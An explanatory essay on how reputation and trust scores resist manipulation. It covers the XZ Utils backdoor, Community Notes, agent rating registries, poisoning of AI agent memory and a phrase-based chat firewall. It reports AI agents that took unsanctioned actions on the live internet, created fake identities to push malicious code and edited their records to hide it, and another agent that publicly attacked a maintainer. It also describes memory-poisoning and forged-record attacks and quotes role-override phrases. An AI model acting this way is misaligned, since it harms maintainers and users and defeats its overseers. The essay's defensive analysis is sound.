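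Still, once there is a reason to distrust a source, its history shows what needs checking. On the day Freund published his warning, Ivan Delalande (2024) asked on the same mailing list for extra scrutiny of recent kernel patches that involved Jia Tan. Collin's full review of XZ Utils took another two months, produced clean releases, and cleared much of the suspected code. For example, one commit had looked suspicious because of its recorded time zone, but Collin had agreed that Jia Tan should submit it under Collin's name.

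### Remedies tested on the XZ case

Maintainers can't ignore a contributor's record altogether. *An update on the UMN affair* notes that maintainers have too little time to review every patch properly and must rely on contributors being trustworthy. It is more practical to limit what a good record allows a contributor to do.

If a risk score adds up a contributor's whole history, past good conduct can offset later harm. Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and a contributor's sound changes score 0.05 each. After 500 changes, the running total of differences from the baseline is −25. A harmful change that scores 0.9 adds 0.8, so the contributor could submit 31 of them before the total rose above zero. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) is a running total that never goes below zero. Good conduct can cancel earlier suspicion but can't build up credit, so the first harmful change would raise this contributor's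 total from 0 to 0.8. A CUSUM would have removed Jia Tan's advantage over a newcomer. But it would have caught the backdoor only if the harmful commits had scored high, and they might not have, because the files that hid the backdoor looked like the test files around them.

A rule that nobody could publish a release alone, however long their record, would have been more useful. The project came close to this in practice. Before version 5.4.5 was released in 2023, Collin noticed that the release package had the wrong file permissions. He questioned Jia Tan, who wouldn't admit to a simple error, and then compared the package with one he had built himself. He found no other difference and let the release go ahead. The same comparison could have exposed the altered build file in the package for version 5.6.0. That file wasn't in the project's shared code, so a reviewer who read only the commits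 would not have seen it. But release packages normally contain some generated files that the shared code lacks, so a reviewer comparing packages would also have needed to recognise this one as wrong.

A second reviewer for sensitive files can still miss things. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan disabled a security feature with a tiny typing error. The project's records list Collin as the committer, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that he probably overlooked the error. Collin's own review found no sign that anyone had faked such records, which supports that conclusion. The test files were even harder to review because they were compressed data that a person can't read. Collin now wants any replacements for some of them to come with the program that generates them, which would give a reviewer something to inspect.

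Projects can also score the damage a change could do. Suppose a fault in the documentation does 1 unit of damage and a fault in a release does 10,000. Using the corrected score above, the expected damage is 0.5 when a stranger edits the documentation and about 20 when a contributor with 500 sound changes publishes a release, so the release deserves about forty times as much attention. The weights are invented, but they show how large potential damage can outweigh a good record.

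People working on XZ couldn't easily see the stakes. The remote login software didn't use XZ code directly, but Debian and several other systems had modified it in a way that brought the XZ code in. The developers of those systems were better placed than Collin to see that a compression library had become part of their login security. A change already under way in early 2024 would have removed the connection.

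Jia Tan's growing control over the project was easier to see. Bug reports began going to an address Jia Tan shared with Collin, then Google's automated testing service began sending Jia Tan the bugs it found, and in January 2024 the project's web page moved to a site Jia Tan controlled. A risk score based on control would have risen while one based on conduct was falling. But these are normal steps in a handover, so the control score would also rise for any honest successor. It could justify closer review but not an accusation.

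The earliest warning signs were in the accounts around Jia Tan, which a score based only on Jia Tan's code would not cover. Kumar and Ens both wanted the same decision, and their email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. An account called Hans Jansen, with no other online presence, contributed code in 2023 that the backdoor later used. In March 2024 the same account urged Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and other unknown accounts joined in.

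Real users of a slow project also complain, sometimes from addresses they use nowhere else. Proving that several accounts belong to one person is hard, but Collin wouldn't have needed proof. A project could ignore demands from unknown accounts when it chooses a maintainer. This would do little harm to an honest complainer, because the project could still read the complaint and fix the bug.

### AI agents as contributors

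Jia Tan took 14 months to go from a first patch to maintainer rights. An AI agent can produce a long list of contributions much faster. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an agent called Kai Gritun, whose account on the code-hosting site GitHub dates from 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had proposed 103 changes to 95 projects, and some important projects had accepted its work. It then emailed maintainers looking for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence.

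The security company Socket warned that this kind of "reputation farming" could be used to prepare attacks like the one on XZ Utils, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). These accounts don't show that Kai Gritun submitted harmful code. The agent also made only about one proposal per project, whereas the XZ Utils attacker worked closely with one maintainer for two years. But an agent can get many changes accepted with little effort, so a score that relies on the number of accepted changes is now easier to inflate.

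Agents can also put pressure on maintainers. In February 2026, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib closed an agent's proposed change, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reports.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported a more serious case. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

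All of this happened between 25 and 28 July, so the fake identities had at most a few days to earn trust. The maintainer's refusal is an encouraging sign for human review of strangers, but it doesn't show what would happen after two years of useful contributions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model developers' safety filters, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI couldn't establish how far the agent understood that the people were real.

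One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A score for one of those accounts would have combined the actions of several agents from separate runs.

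## Community Notes and other scores built from many ratings

The XZ Utils attacker needed to win over one maintainer. A system that pools ratings from thousands of people looks harder to capture, because each rater has little influence. X's Community Notes is a good test of this, because X publishes the code and the ratings. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. By January 2025 the system held 1.85 million notes and 127 million ratings, and about 8% of the notes had "helpful" status.

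### How a note becomes "helpful"

The three answers count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The core of the system is a model that predicts each rating from four parts:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the overall mean, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater term, which is high if rater u is more generous than most.
- i_n is the note term, which is high if note n gets better ratings than the other parts explain.
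- f_u is the rater's position on a scale that the software learns from past ratings. People who tend to like the same notes end up close together, and in practice the scale mostly follows political orientation.
- f_n is the note's position, which is far from zero if the note appeals mainly to one end of the scale.

The software looks for the values that make its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty that keeps the values small when there is little evidence. A note qualifies if its note term is above a threshold, typically 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a second condition, that the note's position is between −0.5 and 0.5.

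Here are four invented raters and two notes.

| Rater | Position | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Dora | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Each note has three "helpful" ratings and one "not helpful". If all four raters are equally generous and we ignore the penalty, fitting the model to a note amounts to drawing a straight line through the average rating at each position. The note term is the height of that line at position 0 minus the overall mean, which we assume is 0.4.

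Note A averages 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the line is at 0.5 in the middle and the note term is 0.1. Note B averages 0.67 on the left and 1 on the right, so the line is at 0.83 in the middle and the note term is 0.43. Only note B passes. If a hundred more people at Ana's position rated note A helpful, its share of helpful ratings would rise from 75% to 99%, but its note term would still be 0.1. One more "helpful" rating from Dora's side would raise the note term.

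### Why a single rating gives nothing away

A rating gives a check far less to examine than an article or a code change does. About 60% of the ratings on X are "helpful" and 37% are "not helpful", so neither answer is unusual. An honest user and an attacker who both rate a note helpful submit the same thing.

A rating doesn't reliably show whether the rater wanted to raise or lower the note's score. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise the note term because it tilts the fitted line, an effect they call undesirable. This means a monitor can't simply look for accounts that praise a bad note.

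Any sign of manipulation is in the accounts' histories and in how they act together. The software infers a rater's position only from their past ratings. One person controlling a group of accounts could therefore build rating histories that make them look like opponents, and the software would then count their agreement on a note as agreement between opposing sides. Selvam and colleagues call this *synthetic consensus*.

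### The fewest ratings that would lift a note

Selvam and colleagues define a note's *manipulation resistance score* as the smallest number of additional ratings that would raise the note term above the threshold. They estimated it offline for real notes less than two weeks old, since X locks the status of older ones. The results depend on how extreme the added raters' positions can be.

| Notes with a note term below | Share needing fewer than 10 ratings, positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Same, positions from −1 to 1 |
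|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the "helpful" threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline result is that fewer than ten ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the notes below the median, if attackers can reach any position that real users hold. The accounts in the study's simulation only reached positions between about −0.4 and 0.4, so 7.0% is the better-supported figure. The notes that raters liked least were safe in both cases, and most of the vulnerable notes were already fairly close to the threshold.

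These figures describe the core model without X's other safeguards, which include a search for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes. They also assume that nobody else reacts, but a note that gains "helpful" status becomes more visible and attracts new ratings, which may cause it to lose that status. On the other hand, the researchers used a step-by-step search that may miss the smallest combination, so the true minimum could be lower for some notes. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. This gave them a way to get a defence deployed, but also an interest in how the system looks.

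### Weighting raters by their record

In the standard model, every rater has the same influence on the note term once the software has accounted for generosity and position. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose multiplying the note term by a weight for each rater, so that people whose past ratings followed the quality of the notes have more influence. The weight is high for someone who rates good notes up and bad notes down, whichever side the notes favour, and low for someone who calls everything helpful.

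Nobody supplies the true quality of the notes, so the method estimates it from the same ratings. It can't simply reward predictable raters, because the most predictable ones include strong partisans. Goyal and colleagues tested rewarding predictability on real data and found that it gave the most influence to people at the extremes.

They tested their method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The weights appear to measure something stable. When the researchers split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated the trait from each, the correlation between the halves was 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. It was only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50, so the estimates for occasional raters are unreliable. The method also needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. In that test, however, "accuracy"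 meant closeness to the same model's later estimate, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also score well. The new method also did better in a separate test on synthetic data, where the quality of the notes was known.

The researchers then simulated two kinds of attack:

- *Careless or partisan raters.* They replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active users with partisan, random or always-helpful ones. If one picks an honest rater and a corrupted one at random, the honest rater had the higher weight about 96% of the time.
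- *Coordinated groups.* Groups of 10 to 80 users with real records all rated good notes from the other side as not helpful. The new method reduced the movement of the targeted notes by between 8.2% and 38.8%. The researchers measured movement as a squared distance, so in ordinary distance the reduction was roughly 4% to 22%.

Protection was weakest against the smallest groups. A likely reason is that each member of a group of ten added only about ten bad ratings to a record of at least fifty earlier ones, so the weights hardly fell. Small groups also matter most for notes that fewer than ten ratings could lift.

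Goyal and colleagues admit that an attacker could build up a weight by rating many notes honestly and then use it on a few targets, much as Jia Tan built up trust by contributing good code. But the attacker would gain less than Jia Tan, who earned the right to publish releases. Only 1% of raters had a weight above 1.45, so even an excellent record adds less than half a vote.

They also point out that a coordinated group could shift the quality estimates themselves, and with them the standard for judging everyone's record. X already uses a simpler version of rater reputation, a filter that removes people whose ratings keep disagreeing with the final result. Truong and colleagues tested it with simulated raters, some of whom rated down any note they thought helpful. The filter worked while these raters were rare. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the results so far that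 the filter no longer removed them, and no helpful note got published. That is about 1,290 of the 10,750 simulated raters, far more accounts than it would take to lift one note. The 12% figure comes from one simulation run per setting, so it is only a rough guide.

### The breakdown point of an average

Many reputation systems take the mean of all ratings. One is ERC-8004, a public registry where AI agents can look up feedback about other agents before paying them for a service. Anyone can post feedback about an agent except its registered owner or operator. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain mean. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the registry's use on three blockchains.

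The *breakdown point* of a summary is the smallest share of bad inputs that can move the result as far as an attacker likes. For example, the ratings 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95 have a mean of 88 and a median (middle value) of 90. If someone replaces the 95 with −10,000, the mean falls to −1,931 but the median only falls to 85. An attacker would have to control three of the five ratings to put the median anywhere they liked. In general, this takes about half the ratings, so the median's breakdown point is about 50%. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because one bad rating is enough however many honest ones there are. The most-rated agent in the registry had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to 0.

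The obvious repair is to limit ratings to a range such as 0 to 100. An attacker then needs more ratings, and the number is

k = n × (τ − m) / (c − τ), rounded up,

where n is the number of existing ratings, m is their mean, τ is the target and c is the highest allowed rating. Raising a mean of 80 to 90 takes as many ratings of 100 as there are existing ratings. This gives real protection to an agent with a long record. Dragging the agent with 1,552 ratings below 90 would take 171 ratings of 0. But most agents have only a few ratings. On each blockchain, the median agent needed just one additional top rating to reach 90.

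Community Notes has a similar limit, since a rating can't go below 0 or above 1. But its note term is still a kind of average, so a few extra ratings can move a note that is close to the threshold.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a *trimmed mean*, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. Either would keep a single absurd rating from distorting the score. But both resist fake ratings only up to a certain share of the total, the breakdown point, so a few fakes can be enough when an agent has few ratings. If an agent has four honest ratings, an attacker needs only five fake ones to control the median. One reviewer had also rated the same agent 1,181 times. The researchers therefore also recommend a cap on how much each reviewer, or each group of reviewers with the same source of money, can contribute.

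The cap on groups could remove a lot of feedback. Using shared funding as the main sign of coordination, the study flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without their feedback, 87% of the rated agents on one blockchain would have no ratings. Some flagged reviewers may be honest, because strangers can also get their first funds from the same place.

### Limits on each person, and evidence that fades

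Limiting how many ratings each account can submit prevents mass rating only if accounts are hard to get. With a limit of twenty ratings a day, someone with ten accounts can still submit two hundred. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) makes this point about a proposed network in which researchers would review each other's papers. The proposal sets reading budgets based on human reading speed. At 238 words a minute, a 7,000-word paper takes about half an hour, so a reviewer who submits a verdict after five minutes can't have read it all. An honest expert may still have skimmed it and spotted a fatal error, so Prost treats the budget as a signal and not as proof.

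Making accounts harder to get burdens honest newcomers as well as fake ones. In Prost's design, a new account can't build a reputation until it has been activated. An existing member can vouch for the newcomer, but loses reputation if the newcomer turns out to be a fake. A researcher who knows no members can instead ask an institution to vouch for them, prove that they are a real person, or first earn independent recognition for their work. However they are activated, newcomers start on probation with limited influence. Nobody has built the system, and its tests used only synthetic data.

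X asks contributors for a verified phone number. Selvam and colleagues estimate that keeping an account eligible costs about $3 a month, and that accounts make up nearly all the cost of raising a note's score. A stricter identity check would raise that cost but exclude some legitimate contributors. X instead added a second calculation that uses only ratings it asked contributors for. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note doesn't get "helpful" status. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. But the result from a small sample can also differ by chance, which would delay a good note.

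Another safeguard recalculates each note term without the most active 0.1% of raters, and if the term falls too low, the note must collect more ratings. This limits the influence of a few busy accounts, but those accounts may belong to the most diligent volunteers. Waiting for more ratings also matters because published notes already take 26 hours to appear on average, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite. By then, most people who will see the post have seen it.

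Giving old ratings less weight is meant to counter attackers who behave well at first. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, so a good record soon stops protecting an agent that turns bad. In simulations, Cairn caught 95% of agents that gave correct answers at first and wrong ones later. The worst possible single rating lowers a new entry's score only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.458.

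These results depend on most raters being honest. When close to half of the simulated agents slandered everyone else, Cairn flagged nearly all the honest agents as bad.

Fading makes honest participants lose their good records. If nobody rates a reliable tool for a few weeks, its score drifts back towards 0.5, the score of an unknown source. Prost's design partly addresses this by storing a separate measure of uncertainty. A newcomer and a researcher with fifty good and fifty bad reports would both score 0.5, but the uncertainty would be 100% for the newcomer and 2% for the researcher. A reader could then distinguish an unknown source from one with a mixed record, although a good record would still fade.

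Bad records fade too. In the simulations, other agents mostly avoided a flagged agent, so it received few new ratings and its score recovered. It then got work and did harm again before Cairn could flag it a second time. A longer half-life would make the warning last longer, but it would also give an agent with a good record more time to do harm before its score fell.

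## False beliefs written into an AI agent's memory

Community Notes and Cairn turn submissions from many sources into scores. An AI agent's long-term memory also collects submissions from many sources, but stores them as text that the agent may later treat as fact.

### How an agent remembers

A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself, so developers connect the agent to a database. After a conversation or task, the agent's software writes entries to the database, either pieces of the original text or short summaries. When the user asks a new question, the software finds the entries that best match it and gives them to the model along with the question.

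The software finds matches by turning each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then scores how close each entry is to the question, with 1 as the highest score. Some systems also count shared words. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an agent that uses the best matches from both methods. Neither method uses information about where an entry came from.

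Suppose a user tells an assistant that their flight leaves at 14:10. Later, while looking for a hotel, the assistant reads a web page that gives the departure time as 16:40, and saves that too. When the user asks about the flight, both entries match. The model has no basis for distinguishing the user's entry from the web page's unless the software kept each entry's *provenance*, a record of its source. Srivastava and He note that existing memory systems rarely keep this record.

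### 360 false entries

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured how much damage such entries can do. The test used Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's company, and 120 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark. Each question had its own memory of about 250 entries from past chats, with the answer among them.

For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer and were worded much like the question. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false entries said 15. The attacker could write only through an untrusted channel, such as a web page or a tool's output, and didn't tune the text against the search software. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the total. Aegis retrieved the 15 best matches for each question, and a model answered using only those.

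Aegis has two defences. It screens the content of each entry before storing it, and it ranks entries partly by provenance when it retrieves them. The screening blocked none of the 360 false entries. The table shows the results for different provenance weights.

| Condition | Correct answers | Share of retrieved entries that were false |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% |
| Attack, no provenance weight | 30.0% | 20.0% |
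| Attack, weight 0.15 (the default) | 31.7% | 20.0% |
| Attack, weight 0.35 | 47.5% | 8.8% |

Without a provenance weight, the model received all three false entries for a typical question, since 20% of 15 is three. In a similar version of the test, the true evidence reached the model for about 99% of questions, but only 32% of the answers were correct. The false entries mostly caused errors by outweighing the true evidence, and rarely kept it from reaching the model.

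Most studies of memory attacks report how often the attacker gets the intended result. Karunanidhi instead measures how useful the memory remains. Counting successful attacks would miss cases where the memory stops giving the right answer without giving the false one, and cases where a defence does harm when nobody is attacking.

### Why screening each entry fails

Aegis screens each item individually. It looks for malformed entries, passwords and personal data, and known forms of prompt injection, and it sometimes also uses a language model to judge the item. In a separate test, it caught 83% of a set of hidden instructions, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5% on harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The 1.5% false-alarm rate in the study's abstract is for a version without the language model, which caught only 62% of the hidden instructions.

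The check is therefore reasonably good at finding instructions. But "You have 15 playlists" contains no instruction, and it reads like "You have 20 playlists". The check could reject the false one only if it had the correct number. It could flag entries that contradict older ones, but people change their plans, so it would flag honest updates too.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) had language models score entries from 0 to 100 for malice. A threshold lenient enough to allow every legitimate action let 26% of attacks succeed, while one strict enough to keep the attack success rate below 5% allowed only a third of legitimate actions. The test had just 27 legitimate cases, so these rates are rough.

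Plain wording may also be the most persuasive. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to five models that were checking factual claims. The models, all now outdated, reached wrong verdicts in 55% of cases when the passages read like neutral news, 42% when they were formal and full of citations, and 37% when they read like rumours.

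Other defences examine the combined effect of retrieved documents. *RAGuard* (2026) removes one document at a time to see whether the answer changes, but if several false documents agree, removing one may not change it. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar documents and discards suspicious groups. It can miss an attack that uses only a few documents, and it may discard legitimate documents that closely agree.

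### Weights and limits in retrieval

Here is the flight example with numbers. The web page has now produced three entries, and the model reads only the top three results. Aegis adds up several terms, but the two that matter here are

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust,

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own entries and 0 for untrusted ones. The default weights are w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, and the stronger setting uses 0.45 and 0.35.

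| Entry | Source | Similarity | Score, w_t = 0.15 | Score, w_t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight leaves at 14:10 | User | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Flight leaves at 16:40 | Web page | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Same claim, reworded | Web page | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Same claim, reworded | Web page | 0.78 | 0.468 | 0.351 |
| Prefers aisle seats | User | 0.36 | 0.321 | 0.407 |
| Likes quiet hotels | User | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.380 |

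Ranked by similarity alone, the three false entries take all three places, and they still do at the default weight. An untrusted entry ranks above one from the user if its similarity is higher by more than w_t × 0.7 / w_s, which is 0.175 at the default setting. In Karunanidhi's test, the false entries led by 0.32, so the default defence did almost nothing.

The stronger setting raises the required lead to 0.544. The true entry now comes first, followed by the notes about seats and hotels. But if the airline really had moved the flight to 16:40, and the three entries came from its emails, the same scores would put the correct time below a note about quiet hotels.

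Karunanidhi also tested this by marking the true evidence as untrusted and adding no false entries. With the stronger weight, correct answers fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the model usually answered that it didn't know. The memory was nearly useless even without an attack. The same weight was less effective at excluding false entries than at excluding true outside evidence. In the main test, some false entries still got through, probably because they matched the wording of the questions so closely.

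This was a deliberate worst case, because real users supply some of the evidence themselves. Karunanidhi estimates that if a tenth of the evidence came through untrusted channels, about a tenth of the answerable questions would be lost.

As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes capping the share of retrieved entries that can come from untrusted content, but hasn't built such a cap. In the flight example, a cap of one untrusted entry would give the model one entry with the time 16:40, the user's entry with 14:10, and the note about seats. A genuine email from the airline would still reach the model.

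A limit per source works similarly, but an attacker could get around it by using three web pages. A cap on all untrusted content works even if nobody links the pages to each other. However, a false entry could then take the only place from a genuine email, especially if the false entry matches the question better.

With either limit, the model still has to choose between conflicting entries. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the rate of wrong verdicts was 8% with no false passages, 40% when one passage in ten was false, and 56% when three in ten were. Reducing the false passages from three to one would remove only about a third of the added errors.

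### Why volume can stop mattering

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory that stores a probability for each possible answer. Each new report's reliability, r, is the lower of two scores, one for how confident its wording sounds and one for how much the system trusts its channel. Confident wording therefore can't raise r above the channel's trust score.

With two possible answers, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by r / (1 − r). A report with a reliability of 0.2 multiplies them by 0.25, so repeating a false claim through such a channel lowers the claim's odds. In a simulation with four trusted reports of the truth, 50 false reports from this channel never changed which answer the system favored. A majority count still gave the true answer after three false reports, but gave the false one after ten.

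The formula treats true reports from that channel the same way. An airline's email with a reliability of 0.2 would make the system less sure of the new departure time. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Raising reliability above 0.5 would let the system learn from such corrections, but enough false reports could also change its beliefs. With two possible answers, no fixed setting lets the system both learn from a channel and resist unlimited repetition. The tests used synthetic data, and Singh assumed that each channel's reliability was already known.

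### Suspicion values attached to entries

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, give each entry a suspicion value, which they call *taint*. It depends on the entry's declared source:

- 0.0 for the system or the agent itself
- 0.4 for a tool or another external source
- 1.0 for an unknown source

A filter rejects entries whose value is above 0.4. The researchers chose this threshold so that entries directly from a tool would pass, but any increase in value as information moved through the system would cause the filter to reject the entry. The filter checks each entry separately, so fifty entries from one web page would all pass.

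The filter is one of five layers in a defence called SENTINEL. The researchers tested it against forged records of the agent's own work, which showed safety checks as already done. Later forgeries cited earlier ones as precedent. In a task that involved importing medical records, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials without a defence and in none with SENTINEL.

The suspicion values didn't contribute to this result. The attack still failed when the researchers removed the taint filter, but it succeeded every time when they removed the Reasoning Guard, a layer that checks the text for signs of forgery. The attacker had labelled the forged entries as the agent's own, so their taint was 0.0. This attacker was more powerful than Karunanidhi's, who couldn't fake a source.

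One of the Reasoning Guard's signals does use history. If an entry cites 15 earlier runs but the memory holds fewer, the guard treats the entry as more suspicious. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless entries, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. It gave little protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and paraphrased the forgeries. Karamchandani and colleagues also mention an optional check that entries' timestamps are consistent. This might help against a slow attack, but they didn't evaluate it.

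### When the agent rewrites what it read

The main objection to all these defences is that an agent can lose track of where an entry came from when it summarises or rewrites what it read. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web page containing an instruction to resume a certain workflow in future. When the agent summarises the page, it records the workflow as the user's own. In one set of tests, 96% to 100% of the malicious cases produced a memory that gave outside content false authority of this kind. The models that wrote the summaries were fairly small and weren't instructed to track sources.

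Looking for signs of an entry's source afterwards didn't work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains that provenance can't be recovered from an entry's wording if an earlier step discarded it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that agents without a memory database have the same problem, because they condense their own context during long sessions.

Louck describes two other ways to hide an entry's origin. A trusted tool can repeat an attacker's text, or several planted entries can appear to confirm each other. In Singh's simulation, sending the false reports through a trusted tool raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 100%.

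One defense is to store the source label separately from the text, where the model that writes the summary can't change it. Xu and colleagues give each claim in a summary the trust level of its least trusted source. If the whole summary took the lowest level instead, one low-trust web page could make a user's own statements untrusted, and a strong provenance weight might then hide them.

Louck tested separate labels with Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model to rewrite entries, and the labels survived the rewriting. Before the agent could take an important action based on an untrusted entry, it needed support from two independent trusted sources or fresh approval from the user. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without this defence and in none with it. The agent was allowed to take 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without the defence. The defence depends on correct labels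 and honest trusted sources. In a separate test where the attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

These rules limit what an agent does, but false entries can still affect what it tells the user. Louck's defence could stop the false web page from leading the agent to pay for a later taxi, but the agent might still tell the user that the flight leaves at 16:40.

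## A chat firewall that scores the whole conversation

In a single chat, the software usually knows who wrote each message, so sources don't get lost as they do in an agent's memory. The problem is how to combine the messages into one score. *Peak + Accumulation*, also by Corll, proposes a formula for this.

The formula is meant for a *proxy*, a program that sits between an application and a language model and can block a request before the model receives it. Cloudflare AI Gateway and AWS Bedrock Guardrails are commercial examples. A proxy has to decide quickly, and asking another model to judge each request would add 100 to 500 milliseconds, cost money, and give attackers a second model to manipulate. Corll's firewall instead searches the text for set phrases, which takes microseconds. The proxy doesn't have to store the conversation, because the application sends the earlier messages with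 each new one.

### From phrases to a score for each turn

The firewall sorts suspicious phrases into categories and gives each category a weight.

| Category | Weight | Typical phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Role confusion | 0.5 | "you are now in developer mode" |
| Instruction seeding | 0.4 | "remember this for later" |
| Deferred authority | 0.3 | "admin said it was ok" |
| Escalation probing | 0.3 | "what if you pretend" |

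A fifth category, with a weight of 0.2, covers repeated messages, which the firewall finds by comparing messages with each other. A turn is one message from the user or a tool, and its score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1. The firewall blocks a request when the whole conversation scores 0.7 or more.

An attacker can easily get around the phrases by rewording, but they make a block easy to explain because an operator can see which words caused it. *SpecGuard* (2026) notes that existing defences against multi-turn attacks generally lack an explicit statement of the rule they enforce.

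### Why an average never reaches the threshold

A plain average hides persistence, and giving later turns more weight doesn't help. *Peak + Accumulation* considers weights that rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. For four turns, the weights are 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2, which add up to 6. If every turn scores 0.5, the weighted average is

(0.5 × 6) / 6 = 0.5.

With twenty turns, the weights add up to 30, and the average is still 0.5. Other weights would make no difference, because an average can't be higher than the highest score in it. If no single turn reaches 0.7, the conversation's score can't either, however many turns it has.

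Corll first tried the weighted average on nine attack conversations written by hand. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and passed, although every user turn in them matched a suspicious phrase.

### The highest turn plus accumulation

The replacement starts from the most suspicious turn and adds to it:

score = highest turn + 0.45 × share of turns that match + bonuses

The total can't go above 1. There are three bonuses:

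- *Variety:* 0.15 for each category after the first.
- *Escalation:* 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three turns in a row.
- *Repetition:* 0.7 if the user sends nearly the same message at least four times in a row. Messages shorter than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) don't count.

The paper works through three conversations of four turns each.

| Turn scores | Highest turn | 0.45 × share | Variety | Total | Result |
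|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.4125 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.875 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | Block |

The weighted average would have allowed all three, with scores of 0.10, 0.23 and 0.50.

The repetition bonus is large because earlier research found that many multi-turn attacks amount to retrying the same request. Corll calls the bonus "near-threshold", but it equals the threshold. The firewall could therefore block someone who pastes in a cover letter four times with small changes, even if the text contains no suspicious phrases.

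### Long, short and mixed conversations

The formula uses the share of turns that match rather than the number, which has some odd effects. The scores below assume that every suspicious turn matches the same category and that no bonus applies.

| Conversation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One turn at 0.5, nothing else | None | Allow |
| One turn at 0.5 and one harmless turn | 0.725 | Block |
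| One turn at 0.5 and two harmless turns | 0.65 | Allow |
| Four turns at 0.5 | 0.95 | Block |
| Twenty turns at 0.5 | 0.95 | Block |
| Six harmless turns, then four at 0.5 | 0.68 | Allow |

The new formula also has a ceiling, so a conversation in which every turn matches scores the same after twenty turns as after four. The ceiling is above the threshold when each turn scores 0.5, but not when the signals are weaker. If every turn scored 0.2, the total would be 0.65 however long the conversation went on. A running total would eventually pass the threshold in that case, but it would also grow in a long harmless conversation unless it subtracted a baseline, as a CUSUM does.

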